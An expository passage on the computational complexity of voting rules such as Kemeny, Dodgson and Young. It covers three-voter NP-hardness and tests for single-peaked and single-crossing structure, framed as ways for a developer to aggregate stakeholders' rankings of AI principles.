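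Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that deciding whether an alternative is a Kemeny winner is complete for Θ₂ᵖ. Earlier papers had shown the same for Dodgson's and Young's rules. *On the complexity of Winner Verification and Candidate Winner* (2020) proves that deciding whether a given alternative belongs to some winning set is also Θ₂ᵖ-complete under the Chamberlin–Courant and Monroe rules, with either rankings or approval ballots.

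| Rule | What it offers a designer | Finding winners |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | an order that few people strongly oppose | polynomial |
| Copeland | an order based on pairwise wins | polynomial |
| Maximal lotteries | odds for a random choice when majorities cycle | polynomial |
| Kemeny | the order of priority closest to the ballots | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Slater | an order that reverses the fewest majorities | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
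| Dodgson | the default that needs the fewest swaps | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Young | the default that needs the fewest voters removed | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Chamberlin–Courant | a menu with something for as many people as possible | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Monroe | a set whose members represent equal groups | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Proportional approval voting | a set that reflects the size of each camp | NP-hard |

In practice, the difference between the two kinds of hardness matters most for public trust. A critic can prove that a developer's published ranking is not the best by producing a better one, but if the ranking is the best, there may be no short proof of that. Zack Fitzsimmons and Edith Hemaspaandra showed in 2021 that checking a proposed Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, so short proofs of optimality exist for every profile only if they also exist for a wide range of other problems that are thought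 to lack them.

### Why Kemeny's rule is hard

Any pair of alternatives divides the voters into two groups, according to which of the two they prefer. Whichever way a collective ranking orders the pair, it disagrees with at least the smaller of these two groups. If it sides with the smaller group, it disagrees with the larger one, and the difference is exactly the margin. The number of disagreements is therefore

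cost = (the sum of the smaller groups over all pairs) + (the sum of the margins that the ranking goes against).

For the 23 voters, the smaller groups add up to 11 + 10 + 8 = 29. The ranking *yzx* goes against only the majority for *x* over *y*, whose margin is 1, so its total disagreement with the voters is 29 + 1 = 30. The ranking *zxy* goes against a majority with a margin of 3, for a total of 32, and *xyz* goes against one with a margin of 7, for a total of 36.

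The first sum is the same for every ranking, so only the second matters. The alternatives can be drawn as dots, with an arrow from the majority's choice in each pair to the other alternative, labeled with the margin. A ranking corresponds to a way of reversing some arrows so that no cycle remains, and Kemeny's rule selects a ranking that minimizes the total margin of the reversed arrows. Finding such a ranking is the feedback arc set problem, which was also on Karp's list.

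So far this shows only that anyone who can solve feedback arc set can compute Kemeny's rule. Proving that Kemeny's rule is hard requires the converse, that anyone who can compute it can solve feedback arc set. For that, voters' rankings must be able to produce the graphs that make feedback arc set difficult. David McGarvey showed in 1953 that every pattern of majorities can arise from some profile. Two voters are enough to create an arrow from *a* to *b*. One ranks *a* first, *b* second and the rest in any order. The other ranks the rest first, in reverse order, and then *a* and *b*. The two cancel out on every pair except *a* and *b*, where *a* gains a margin of 2. Adding two such voters for each arrow reproduces the whole graph.

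For the cycle from *a* to *b* to *c* and back to *a*, this recipe gives six voters, two each with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, which is Condorcet's three-voter example with each voter doubled. Since the recipe works for any graph and needs only a moderate number of voters, a fast algorithm for Kemeny's rule would also solve feedback arc set. Most hardness results for rules based on the majority relation start from McGarvey's theorem, according to *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017).

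### Three voters are enough

McGarvey's recipe uses many voters, but a developer who consults only a few stakeholders, such as a regulator, a panel of users and the company's own staff, may still face the hardness. With two rankings the problem is easy, because either one is a Kemeny ranking. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, who wanted to combine the results of several web search engines, proved that the problem is NP-hard for four voters and for every larger even number. They left three voters as an open question.

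Hardness is more difficult to prove for an odd number of voters because ties are impossible. Every pair of alternatives is then joined by an arrow, while the graphs in the usual proofs have many pairs without one. Whether feedback arc set is hard on these complete graphs, called tournaments, was an open question from 1992 until Noga Alon proved in 2006 that it is. Bachmeier and colleagues later proved hardness for as few as seven voters.

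Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, settled the question in July 2026. The proof translates the maximum cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into a left and a right group so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Its main building block is a vote in which three people rank six alternatives as follows:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
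|---|---|---|
| *aefbcd* | *bdface* | *cdeabf* |

Each of the 15 pairs splits two to one, so any collective ranking has at least 15 disagreements. Cycles add at least three more. Only two of the 720 possible rankings, *abcdef* and *daebfc*, reach the minimum of 18.

Peters gives each point of the network its own copy of this block, in which the ranking *abcdef* stands for "left" and *daebfc* for "right". Each of the six alternatives becomes a large group of alternatives that the voters rank side by side, which keeps the copies from interfering with one another. Each link adds two more alternatives. One causes fewer disagreements if at least one end of the link is on the left, and the other if at least one end is on the right. Both reductions are possible only when the link has one end on each side, so the maximum cut can be read from the best collective ranking.

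Adding two voters with opposite rankings does not change any margin, so hardness for three voters implies hardness for five, seven and so on. Together with the earlier results for even numbers, this shows that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard for every fixed number of voters that is three or more.

GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found the reduction after Peters gave it two earlier papers and a warning about an approach that looked like a dead end. It produced a complicated proof for five voters after working autonomously for about six hours and 45 minutes, and later a proof for three after roughly four hours. Peters then simplified the construction with help from that model and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and formalised the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

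*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) independently proved the same result and classified related questions. Deciding whether an alternative can come first in a Kemeny ranking is Θ₂ᵖ-complete even with three voters, and so is deciding whether some Kemeny ranking places one given alternative above another. A developer would ask the second question about two conflicting principles.

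These proofs show that having few voters does not make the problem easy in general, but they do not show that three stakeholders with 30 principles would struggle to compute a result. The smallest network that fits Peters's construction has seven points and one link, and it produces a vote on about 172 million alternatives. Peters chose the group sizes to keep the proof simple, so smaller difficult examples surely exist, but hardness still depends on the number of alternatives growing.

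If three stakeholders submitted the rankings in the six-alternative block, two specifications would be equally good under Kemeny's rule, one with *a* as the top priority and the other with *d*. They differ on six of the 15 pairs of alternatives, and the developer would have to choose between them on other grounds.

Madarasi shows that if more than two-thirds of the voters agree on every pair, the majority relation is a ranking and is the only Kemeny ranking, so it is easy to compute. Suppose three such majorities formed a cycle. Fewer than a third of the voters would oppose each one, so at least one voter would agree with all three, which is impossible because a voter's ranking has no cycles. Any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three, because every pair has a clear majority. If the guaranteed agreement is two-thirds or less, finding a Kemeny ranking remains NP-hard for every fixed number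 of voters from three upwards.

Other ways of averaging rankings are no easier to compute. The median, the mean and the egalitarian compromise were all convex problems for numerical weights, which can move gradually towards a better compromise, whereas rankings change only in discrete steps. Kemeny's rule corresponds to the median. Squared Kemeny minimises the sum of squared distances to the voters' rankings and behaves more like a mean, while Egalitarian Kemeny minimises the largest distance. Peters notes that these two rules are now also known to be hard with three voters.

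### The hardness comes from cycles

The Borda count also depends only on the margins, but it is easy to compute. In *Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules*, Zwicker (2018) explains the difference by splitting the margins into an acyclic part and a cyclic part. In the acyclic part, every alternative has a score, and the margin of one alternative over another is the difference between their scores. The cyclic part is the remainder, which consists entirely of flows around cycles.

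With three alternatives, the cyclic part is the average margin around the cycle. For the 23 voters, the margins from *x* to *y* to *z* and back to *x* are 1, 3 and 7, so the average is 11/3. Subtracting it gives the acyclic part:

| Pair | Margin | Cyclic part | Acyclic part | Difference in Borda scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* over *y* | 1 | 11/3 | −8/3 | −4 |
| *y* over *z* | 3 | 11/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
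| *z* over *x* | 7 | 11/3 | 10/3 | 5 |

The acyclic part is two-thirds of the difference in Borda scores in every row. If the cyclic part were zero, the majorities would form the Borda ranking *zyx*, and Kemeny's rule would return that ranking too. Zwicker shows that whenever the cyclic part is zero, Kemeny's rule coincides with Borda's and can be computed in polynomial time. So when Kemeny's rule is hard to compute, the difficulty comes from the cyclic part.

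Votes can have a cyclic part even when their majorities form no cycle. In the earlier vote with three ballots *abc* and two *bca*, the majorities form the ranking *abc*, which Kemeny's rule returns at once. The margins around the cycle from *a* to *b* to *c* and back are 1, 5 and −1, which leaves a cyclic part of 5/3. This cyclic part is why Borda elects *b* instead of *a*. A designer who prefers Kemeny's rule to Borda because it respects majorities therefore cares about the same part of the votes that can make Kemeny's rule hard to compute.

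The ballot format also matters. Zwicker studies a family of rules in which voters sort the alternatives into *j* tiers and the result has *k* tiers. If the ballots have only two tiers, such as "approve" and "do not approve", the cyclic part is always zero, and ranking principles by number of approvals is optimal. If the result has only two tiers, the cyclic part does not affect it. A developer could therefore collect full rankings and still efficiently choose which principles to include, by keeping those with above-average Borda scores.

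Hardness starts when the ballots and the result both have three tiers. A team that asked people to sort principles into "must", "should" and "may", and wanted a collective list in the same form, would face an NP-hard problem. The underlying partition problem remains NP-complete even when the majority relation has no cycles, because hidden cycles are enough to make it hard.

### What the hardness rests on since October 2026

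These rules are thought to have no polynomial-time algorithms because P is believed to differ from NP. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not affect that belief, but it does affect more precise results about how much time a hard problem must take.

OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on 16 October with no human input. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time for *n* variables as 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*)). The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than *n*.

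Some lower bounds for voting rules did lose their support. Karpinski and Schudy, in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation* (2010), gave an algorithm for Kemeny's rule whose running time is exponential only in the square root of the optimal cost. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also showed that no algorithm for the weighted feedback arc set problem behind the rule could have an exponent that grows more slowly than this square root. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022) relied on the hypothesis and its stronger version for lower bounds on committee rules, including the family that contains proportional approval voting.

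Brunner and colleagues recover many such bounds in a slightly weaker form by replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older one from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It states that no algorithm solves satisfiability on inputs of length *L* in time 2^(*L*^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with it. Under this assumption, a translation from 3-SAT that squares the size of the input still rules out exponents of *L*^(1/2−ε), where the refuted hypothesis ruled out anything below √*L*. If the translation behind Karpinski and Schudy's bound has the usual form, their square-root bound still holds with the same tiny loss.

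The new algorithms also make no practical difference. Szeider calculated that the faster of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search below 2^131071 variables and clauses. The version in the main text searches exhaustively below about 2^(10^10) variables. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, examined when Anthropic's method would beat the best existing algorithms. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, even after several improvements, it would do so only from about 2^420 clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general 3-SAT, Majdoddin's lower bound implies that no algorithm in a class containing all known constructions of this kind can gain an advantage below about 2^6000 variables.

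Even in theory, the speed-up applies to only some of the problems behind voting rules. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover among the problems that gain, and the Chamberlin–Courant question therefore gains too when each person approves two principles. Problems whose natural translation into 3-SAT needs about *n* log *n* variables do not gain in this way. Kemeny's rule has the same limitation, because writing down a ranking of *m* alternatives takes about *m* log *m* bits. Running the new algorithm on those bits would take longer than existing exact methods, which need roughly 2^*m* steps.

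## Testing whether value rankings have a simplifying structure

Most fast algorithms for structured profiles need the structure as an input. For example, an algorithm that uses a left-to-right axis needs each alternative's position on it. A developer who has only the ballots must therefore find an axis first, which is worthwhile only if it takes less work than computing the voting rule directly. The search takes almost no computation for one-dimensional structures, but it is NP-hard for structures with two or more dimensions.

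### Finding an axis from the ends inwards

John Bartholdi and Michael Trick published a polynomial-time test for single-peaked profiles in 1986. Elkind and colleagues describe a faster version that builds the axis from the outside in. It uses the fact that, on a valid axis, no voter ranks an alternative below others on both sides of it.

1. List every alternative that some voter ranks last. If there are three or more, no axis exists, because only the two ends of an axis can come last.
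2. If there are two, put them at the two ends. If there is only one, put it in the leftmost free position and repeat with the remaining alternatives until a round produces two.
3. Cross the placed alternatives off the ballots and again list those that come last. Each of them, say *x*, must go next to the innermost alternative placed so far on the left, *l*, or on the right, *r*. Suppose some voter prefers *r* to *x* and *x* to *l*, and also prefers another unplaced alternative to *x*. Then *x* must go next to *l*, because next to *r* it would be a valley. The mirror image of this rule can force *x* next to *r*.
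4. If the rule forces two alternatives into the same position, or one alternative into both, no axis exists. If it forces nothing, either position works. Repeat from step 3 until at most one alternative remains, and put it in the gap.

In the earlier example, five voters ranked principles from *a* (follow the user's choice) to *e* (refuse whenever harm is possible). Their rankings were *abcde*, *bacde*, *cbdae*, *dceba* and *edcba*. Only *a* and *e* are ever ranked last, so they go at the ends of the axis. Without them the rankings are *bcd*, *bcd*, *cbd*, *dcb* and *dcb*, and now only *b* and *d* are ranked last. Voter 4 ranks *c* and *e* above *b*, and *b* above *a*, so *b* must go next to *a*. Voter 1 ranks *a* and *c* above *d*, and *d* above *e*, so *d* must go next to *e*. This leaves *c* in the middle, so the axis is *abcde*.

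The sixth voter put both extremes above the three compromises, so whichever compromise this voter ranks last joins *a* and *e* on the list. This ends the search in the first round.

The number of steps grows in proportion to *mn*, the number of entries on the ballots. A thousand rankings of 75 principles have 75,000 entries, which a laptop can process in a moment.

Some profiles fit several axes. If all voters rank the same group of alternatives above all the others, reversing the part of the axis that holds that group gives another valid axis. Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1994 that such reversals produce every valid axis. In the five-voter example, the only such group is the full set, so the axis is unique apart from its mirror image. A developer who wants to interpret an axis, for instance as increasing caution, should first check how many other axes fit equally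 well.

### A test by hand

When there are few alternatives, a simpler check can be done by hand. To pass, every set of three alternatives must contain at least one that no voter ranks last among the three. A single-peaked profile always passes, because the middle alternative of the three would be a valley if a voter ranked it last. Five principles make ten such sets. With the sixth voter, the set *a*, *c*, *e* fails, because voter 1 ranks *e* last, voter 5 ranks *a* last and voter 6 ranks *c* last.

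Rankings can pass this test even when no axis exists. Two voters with the rankings *adbc* and *cdba* pass automatically, since two people can put at most two of any three alternatives last. But *a* and *c* each come last overall, so they would have to be the ends of the axis. Each voter's top two must also be neighbours, so *d* would have to be next to both *a* and *c*, which leaves no position for *b*.

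Ballester and Haeringer proved in 2011 that every profile without an axis contains either three voters who each put a different one of three alternatives last, or two voters who clash over four alternatives as in this example. A developer can therefore always explain why a profile has no axis by pointing to two or three ballots.

Even without an axis, a profile that passes the hand test has no majority cycles if the number of voters is odd. Suppose majorities preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Any two majorities share at least one voter. A voter in the first and second majorities ranks *c* last of the three, one in the second and third ranks *a* last, and one in the first and third ranks *b* last, so the profile would fail the test.

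### Putting the voters in order

The test for single-crossing profiles is a search for an order of the voters. The distance between two voters is the number of pairs of options they rank differently, the same count that Kemeny's rule adds up. If three voters are in single-crossing order, any pair that switches between the first and second voters stays switched for the third, so the distance from the first voter to the third is the sum of the other two distances.

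The algorithm picks two voters with different rankings and compares every other voter with both. In each comparison, the longest of the three distances between the voters shows which one is in the middle. If the two shorter distances do not add up to the longest, the profile is not single-crossing. The algorithm then places everyone on the correct side of the first voter, in order of distance from that voter, and checks that the distances add up along the whole line. Its running time grows with *nm* log *m*, slightly faster than the number of ballot entries. The order is unique, except that it can be reversed and voters with identical ballots can swap places.

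In the example, voters 1 to 5 are at distances 0, 1, 4, 8 and 10 from voter 1. Neighbours differ on 1, 3, 4 and 2 pairs, and these differences add up to the distances from voter 1. If the sixth voter ranks the principles *aebcd*, the distance from voter 1 is 3, which would put this voter between voters 2 and 3. But voters 2 and 6 disagree on four pairs, so the distances from voter 1 to voter 2 and from voter 2 to voter 6 add up to 5 instead of 3.

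### Placing everyone on a line or in a plane

A 1-Euclidean profile needs actual positions, which takes more than an order. A voter at *v* prefers an alternative at *a* to one at *b* when (*v* − *a*)² < (*v* − *b*)². Multiplying out and cancelling *v*² gives

2*v*(*b* − *a*) < *b*² − *a*².

If *a* lies to the left of *b*, dividing by *b* − *a* leaves *v* < (*a* + *b*)/2, so the voter is to the left of the midpoint. Once the order of the alternatives is known, every such condition is linear, and a linear program can either find positions that satisfy them all or show that none exist.

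Not every single-peaked axis gives a suitable order. The rankings *bcad* and *cbda* are single-peaked on both *abcd* and *dbca*, but only *abcd* allows positions that fit both rankings. On *dbca*, the first voter would have to be left of the second because of how the two voters rank *b* and *c*, but right of the second because of how they rank *a* and *d*. Doignon and Falmagne's method chooses an axis that matches the order of the voters, and they proved that if any axis works, this one does.

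Profiles of up to five alternatives don't require the linear program, because it is enough to check that they are both single-peaked and single-crossing. Chen and Grottke (2018), in *Small One-Dimensional Euclidean Preference Profiles*, used a computer to find positions on a line for every such profile. The smallest profile that has both properties but no such positions has three voters and six alternatives.

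In a plane, each position has two coordinates, and the condition becomes

2*v*₁(*b*₁ − *a*₁) + 2*v*₂(*b*₂ − *a*₂) < *b*₁² + *b*₂² − *a*₁² − *a*₂².

There is no longer a single factor to divide by, so the inequalities still contain products of voters' and alternatives' unknown coordinates. The test must now determine whether any real numbers satisfy a list of polynomial inequalities. Such problems make up a complexity class called the existential theory of the reals. The class contains all of NP, and a computer can solve any problem in it with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not in polynomial time.

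Peters (2016) proved in *Recognising Multidimensional Euclidean Preferences* that the test is complete for this class in every fixed dimension of two or more. For the plane, the proof starts from a table specifying the side of each line on which each point should lie. Deciding whether such points and lines exist was already known to be complete for the class. Peters turns each point into a voter and each line into two alternatives, and the voter's preference between the two records the side. Voters who prefer one alternative to another all lie on the same side of the line halfway between them, so positions that fit the profile would also provide the points and lines. Conversely, points and lines that fit the table would provide positions for the profile.

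All voters in this construction rank the pairs in the same order, which makes the profiles single-peaked. A single-peaked profile can therefore fail to fit in a plane. Some profiles that fit need coordinates with exponentially many digits, so no polynomial-time algorithm can output positions for every such profile, even if P equals NP.

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists the problem as equally hard for approval ballots. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each dimension, the problem is in NP, but it seems to be unknown whether it is NP-hard. Statisticians use unfolding programs that improve an approximate placement step by step but are not guaranteed to find an exact one.

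Two looser structures also have fast tests. A profile is single-peaked on a circle if, for every number k, each voter's top k alternatives form an unbroken arc. It is single-peaked on a tree, a connected network without loops, if each voter's top k alternatives always form a connected part of the tree. Trick's test for trees works from the outside in, like the test for an axis, because any alternative that a voter ranks last must be at the tip of a branch.

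| Structure | Work to test for it | Finite list of forbidden patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | *mn* | yes |
| Single-crossing | *nm* log *m* | yes |
| Single-peaked on a circle | *mn* | yes |
| Single-peaked on a tree | *m*²*n* | no |
| 1-Euclidean | polynomial, with a linear program | no |
| *d*-Euclidean, *d* ≥ 2 | complete for the existential theory of the reals | no |

### How demanding the exact tests are

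An axis of *m* values allows only 2^(*m*−1) rankings because, when a ranking is filled in from last place up, every place except first must go to a value at one of the two ends of what remains of the axis. The share of all possible rankings that fit the axis shrinks quickly as *m* grows.

| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked on a given axis | Most different rankings in a single-crossing profile |
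|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 (67%) | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 (33%) | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 (13%) | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 (0.014%) | 46 |

If two people ranked ten principles at random, the chance that some axis fits both rankings would be below 4 per cent. For three people, it would be at most about 1 in 200,000. With many voters, the single-crossing condition is even more restrictive, because a thousand people could submit at most 46 different rankings of the ten principles.

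An exact fit on a long list with many voters would be strong evidence of shared structure, but a failure is much weaker evidence against it. If each of 1,000 voters independently has a 99 per cent chance of submitting a ranking that fits a certain axis, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. A single voter who carelessly ranks ten principles at random will almost always break the structure, since a random ranking fits a given axis only about once in 7,000 tries.

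### Measuring how close a profile comes

Because exact structure is fragile, researchers also measure how much they must change a profile to obtain it. They can count the voters or alternatives they must delete, or the swaps of neighbouring alternatives they must make on the ballots. With the sixth voter's ranking *aebcd* included, the example needs one voter deleted, one alternative deleted (*e*), or three swaps to become single-peaked.

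Deleting voters makes sense when a few people misunderstood the task, although the sixth voter here may hold a considered view. Deleting alternatives makes sense when a few items don't belong on the axis, but it discards everyone's opinion of them, and here it would remove the strictest principle. Counting swaps makes finer distinctions, because a ballot with one small slip adds less to the total than one that contradicts the axis throughout.

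Clone width accounts for near-duplicate alternatives. A group of alternatives is a clone set if every voter ranks them next to one another, in any order. The single-peaked width of a profile is the smallest *k* for which merging clone sets of at most *k* alternatives each can make the profile single-peaked. Suppose a list has three wordings of each principle, and people agree on an axis for the principles but not on the best wording. If every voter keeps the three wordings together, the width is at most three. A single voter who separates them can raise the width sharply. In the six-voter example, the only group of two or more alternatives that stays together on every ballot is the full set of five, so the width is five, the maximum.

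| Change to the profile | To make it single-peaked | To make it single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the fewest voters | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Delete the fewest alternatives | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Make the fewest swaps | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Merge the smallest clone sets (width) | polynomial | polynomial |

Finding the fewest voters to delete to make a profile single-crossing is easy because the remaining voters form a line. A program tries each voter as the leftmost and draws an arrow from one voter to another if the second disagrees with the leftmost on every pair of options that the first does, plus at least one more. The voters along any path of arrows from the leftmost voter form a single-crossing profile, so the longest path keeps the most voters. That path is easy to find because the arrows cannot form a loop.

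Finding the fewest voters to delete to make a profile single-peaked is at least as hard as vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest dots that together touch every line. In the encoding, each dot becomes a voter and each line becomes three alternatives. The voters at the two ends of a line each rank a different one of its three alternatives last among the three, and everyone else ranks the remaining one last. A single-peaked profile can't have each of the three ranked last by some voter. Deleting either end voter removes this conflict, so the fewest deletions correspond to the fewest dots. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a solution with at most twice the minimum number of deletions.

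Finding the fewest swaps that make a profile single-peaked is closely related to Kemeny's rule. An earlier proof translated Kemeny votes with four voters into this swap problem with eight. In the 2026 paper on three voters, Peters notes that the same translation can now start from three, so the swap problem is NP-hard for as few as six voters.

The difficulty is mostly in finding the best axis. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) shows that the single-peaked measures it studies can be computed in polynomial time once the axis is given. For example, a program can count deleted voters by checking each ballot against the axis. Five principles have 60 axes, not counting mirror images, and ten have about 1.8 million, so a computer can try them all and count the voters who fit each one. The NP-hardness of this measure therefore doesn't matter for short lists of values.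 Fixing the order of the voters helps less with single-crossing profiles, because the measures based on deleting alternatives or counting swaps stay NP-hard.

A developer who suspects that two camps arrange the values along different axes can test in polynomial time whether the voters split into two groups, each with its own axis. For three or more groups, the problem is NP-complete.

### How the tests can mislead

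The best axis always fits some voters by chance. With three values, an axis with the value least often ranked last in the middle fits at least two-thirds of the voters, however they rank the values. With four values, some axis always fits at least a third. A developer should therefore compare the share of voters who fit with what random rankings of the same size would give, or fix the axis before looking at the ballots.

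If a structure is loose enough, any set of rankings will fit it. In *Recognizing Single-Peaked Preferences on an Arbitrary Graph*, Escoffier, Spanjaard and Tydrichová (2020) generalise the axis to any network of alternatives and point out that if every alternative is linked to every other, all profiles fit. A fit is informative only when the network has few links, and finding the network with the fewest links that still fits a profile is NP-hard. Euclidean placements have the same weakness, because *n* voters always fit in *n* dimensions, however many alternatives they rank. Unfolding programs that tolerate ties in distance can also produce a meaningless solution that puts all the voters at the centre of a circle and all the alternatives on its edge.

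When ballots contain ties, a profile can pass the usual test for an axis and still have majority cycles. The test, which takes polynomial time, accepts a profile if the ties can be broken so that an axis fits. An axis is useful because it rules out majority cycles when there are no ties, but that guarantee can fail when there are. Suppose one voter has the ranking *bac*, two have *cba*, and two put *a* first and are indifferent between *b* and *c*. All five fit the axis *abc* if the ties are broken in favor of *b*. Yet *b* beats *a* by three to two, *a* beats *c* by three to two, and *c* beats *b* by two to one, with two voters indifferent.

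Missing entries cause a similar problem, because less complete rankings are more likely to fit a shared axis. They also make the test harder. Deciding whether incomplete rankings can be completed so that they share an axis is NP-complete, although it is easy when the axis is given.

If each person makes only one comparison, the data are consistent with single-peaked preferences on any axis. Ordering the alternatives along the axis from left to right and from right to left gives two single-peaked rankings, one of which agrees with the person's comparison. Completing everyone's preferences this way produces at most two different rankings, one the reverse of the other, so the completed profile is also single-crossing and 1-Euclidean. Preference data with one comparison per person therefore cannot show whether people's values share any of these structures. An axis can be ruled out only if someone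 makes at least two comparisons. For example, a person who ranks *b* below both *a* and *c* rules out every axis on which *b* lies between them.

The questionnaire can also produce the single-peaked structure itself. A developer who assumes an axis can get a person's ranking of ten principles with nine questions. In each one, the person picks which of the two principles at the ends of the axis they like less, and that principle is removed before the next question. Without the assumption, some rankings need at least 22 comparisons. But the short questionnaire always produces a single-peaked ranking, even if the person's real opinion is not single-peaked, so a developer who wants to test for an axis has to collect the ballots without assuming one.

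## Computing results from one-dimensional preferences

Peters proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard even for three voters if they may rank the alternatives in any order. If the rankings are single-peaked on a shared axis, or the voters fit a single-crossing order, computing the rule's result takes little more than counting, however many people vote. Most other hard rules also become easy to compute. For rules that return a ranking or a single winner, this is because majority cycles disappear, while rules that return a set of principles need algorithms that proceed along the axis or the voter order.

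### The median peak

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied votes over options on a line. If the voters are ordered by where their favourites lie, the middle voter's favourite is called the median peak. Black showed that when the number of voters is odd, the median peak is the Condorcet winner. The middle voter and everyone further right in the order have favourites at or to the right of the median peak. Any rival to the left of the median peak is further from those favourites in the same direction, so all these voters, who form a majority, like it less. The same argument works for a rival on the right, using the middle voter and everyone further left.

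Repeating this step produces a full ranking. In the example with five principles of increasing caution, the voters' rankings were *abcde*, *bacde*, *cbdae*, *dceba* and *edcba*. The median peak is *c*, so *c* beats everything else. After *c* is removed from every ballot, the rankings are still single-peaked, the favourites are *a*, *b*, *b*, *d* and *e*, and the new median peak is *b*. After *b* is removed too, the favourites are *a*, *a*, *d*, *d* and *e*, so *d* comes next. Of the remaining two, *a* beats *e* by three votes to two. Each principle beats every principle ranked below it, so the majority relation is the ranking *cbdae* and has no cycle.

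This is also the only Kemeny ranking, because it agrees with the majority in all ten contests. It has 17 disagreements, one for each vote on the losing side of a contest.

In a single-crossing profile, the majority relation is the middle voter's ranking. When the voters are in single-crossing order, the preference between any two alternatives *x* and *y* switches at most once along the line. So if the middle voter prefers *x* to *y*, everyone on at least one side does too, and that side and the middle voter together form a majority. In the example, the majority relation is voter 3's ballot, *cbdae*.

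A developer could present such a result as the view of an actual participant. Single-peaked profiles don't always allow this. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, voters submit the rankings *abcd*, *bcda* and *cbad*, and the majority ranking is *bcad*, which nobody submitted. But with an odd number of voters, the majority ranking is always single-peaked on the same axis, so it can't put two extremes above a compromise that lies between them.

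A developer can use all this without finding the axis. Peters (2016), in *Single-Peakedness and Total Unimodularity*, points out that most methods for Kemeny's rule begin by tallying every pairwise contest, so a program might as well check at that stage whether the majorities form a ranking. With 75 principles, there are 2,775 contests. The check can also succeed on profiles that have no axis, so for Kemeny's rule an axis is useful mainly as a guarantee in advance. A developer with good reason to expect one can commit to the rule before seeing any ballots.

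The choice of rule still matters when preferences fit an axis. The earlier vote with three ballots *abc* and two *bca* is single-peaked on the axis *abc*, but Kemeny's rule and the Borda count elect different alternatives.

### Even numbers of voters

If voter 5 drops out of the example, the two middle voters are voters 2 and 3, with the rankings *bacde* and *cbdae*. In a single-crossing profile with an even number of voters, a strict majority prefers one alternative to another exactly when both middle voters do. Voters 2 and 3 disagree on three pairs (*a* and *c*, *a* and *d*, *b* and *c*), so those three contests are tied.

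The strict majorities still contain no cycle, but the ties are not transitive. *a* ties with *c* and *c* ties with *b*, yet *b* beats *a* by three votes to one. Every ranking that respects the strict majorities is a Kemeny ranking. Five rankings do so here, each with 11 disagreements, and some put *b* first while others put *c* first. A small panel should therefore have an odd number of members or agree on a tie-break beforehand. In a survey of a thousand people, an exact tie on any particular pair is unlikely.

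When preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the Young and Dodgson rules elect the median peak, since it is the Condorcet winner. Felix Brandt and colleagues, whose results Elkind and colleagues survey, showed that the winners under both rules are also easy to find when the number of voters is even. In the even case, Dodgson's rule always elects from the alternatives that lose to no other alternative, but it may elect only some of them.

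With four voters, neither *b* nor *c* loses a pairwise contest. Dodgson's rule elects *b* because it needs only one swap, of *b* and *c* on voter 3's ballot, to become the Condorcet winner, while *c* is tied with two rivals and needs two. Young's rule leaves *b* and *c* tied, because removing one voter is enough to make either the Condorcet winner (voter 4 for *b*, voter 1 for *c*).

### Scoring every alternative

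A developer may want to publish how far each rejected policy was from winning. That requires computing a score for every alternative, not just finding the winner. The scores for the five-voter example are as follows.

| Principle | Dodgson: swaps needed | Young: voters to remove | Kemeny: disagreements if ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| *d* | 2 | 2 | 19 |
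| *a* | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| *e* | 6 | 4 | 25 |

The Kemeny column is the easiest to compute. For each principle, a program puts that principle first and orders the others by majority. The result shows how much overriding the vote would increase disagreement. If a regulator insisted that *e* come first, for instance, the best possible ranking would have 25 disagreements instead of 17.

For the Young column, the program removes voters from one end of the single-crossing order, which changes who is in the middle. Only voter 2 ranks *b* first, so making *b* win with the fewest removals means removing voters 4 and 5, which puts voter 2 in the middle.

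*Election Score Can Be Harder Than Winner* (Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra, 2018) gives a simple formula for Dodgson scores on single-peaked profiles, which had been an open problem. Take an alternative *p* and a voter who prefers something else. The rivals this voter ranks above *p* form an unbroken stretch on one side of *p*, starting right beside it. So everyone who prefers a distant rival to *p* also prefers every rival between them to *p*, and those nearer rivals have at least as many supporters against *p*. If *p* needs extra votes against the distant rival, it needs at least as many against each nearer one, so no swap is wasted when *p* moves to the top of a ballot.

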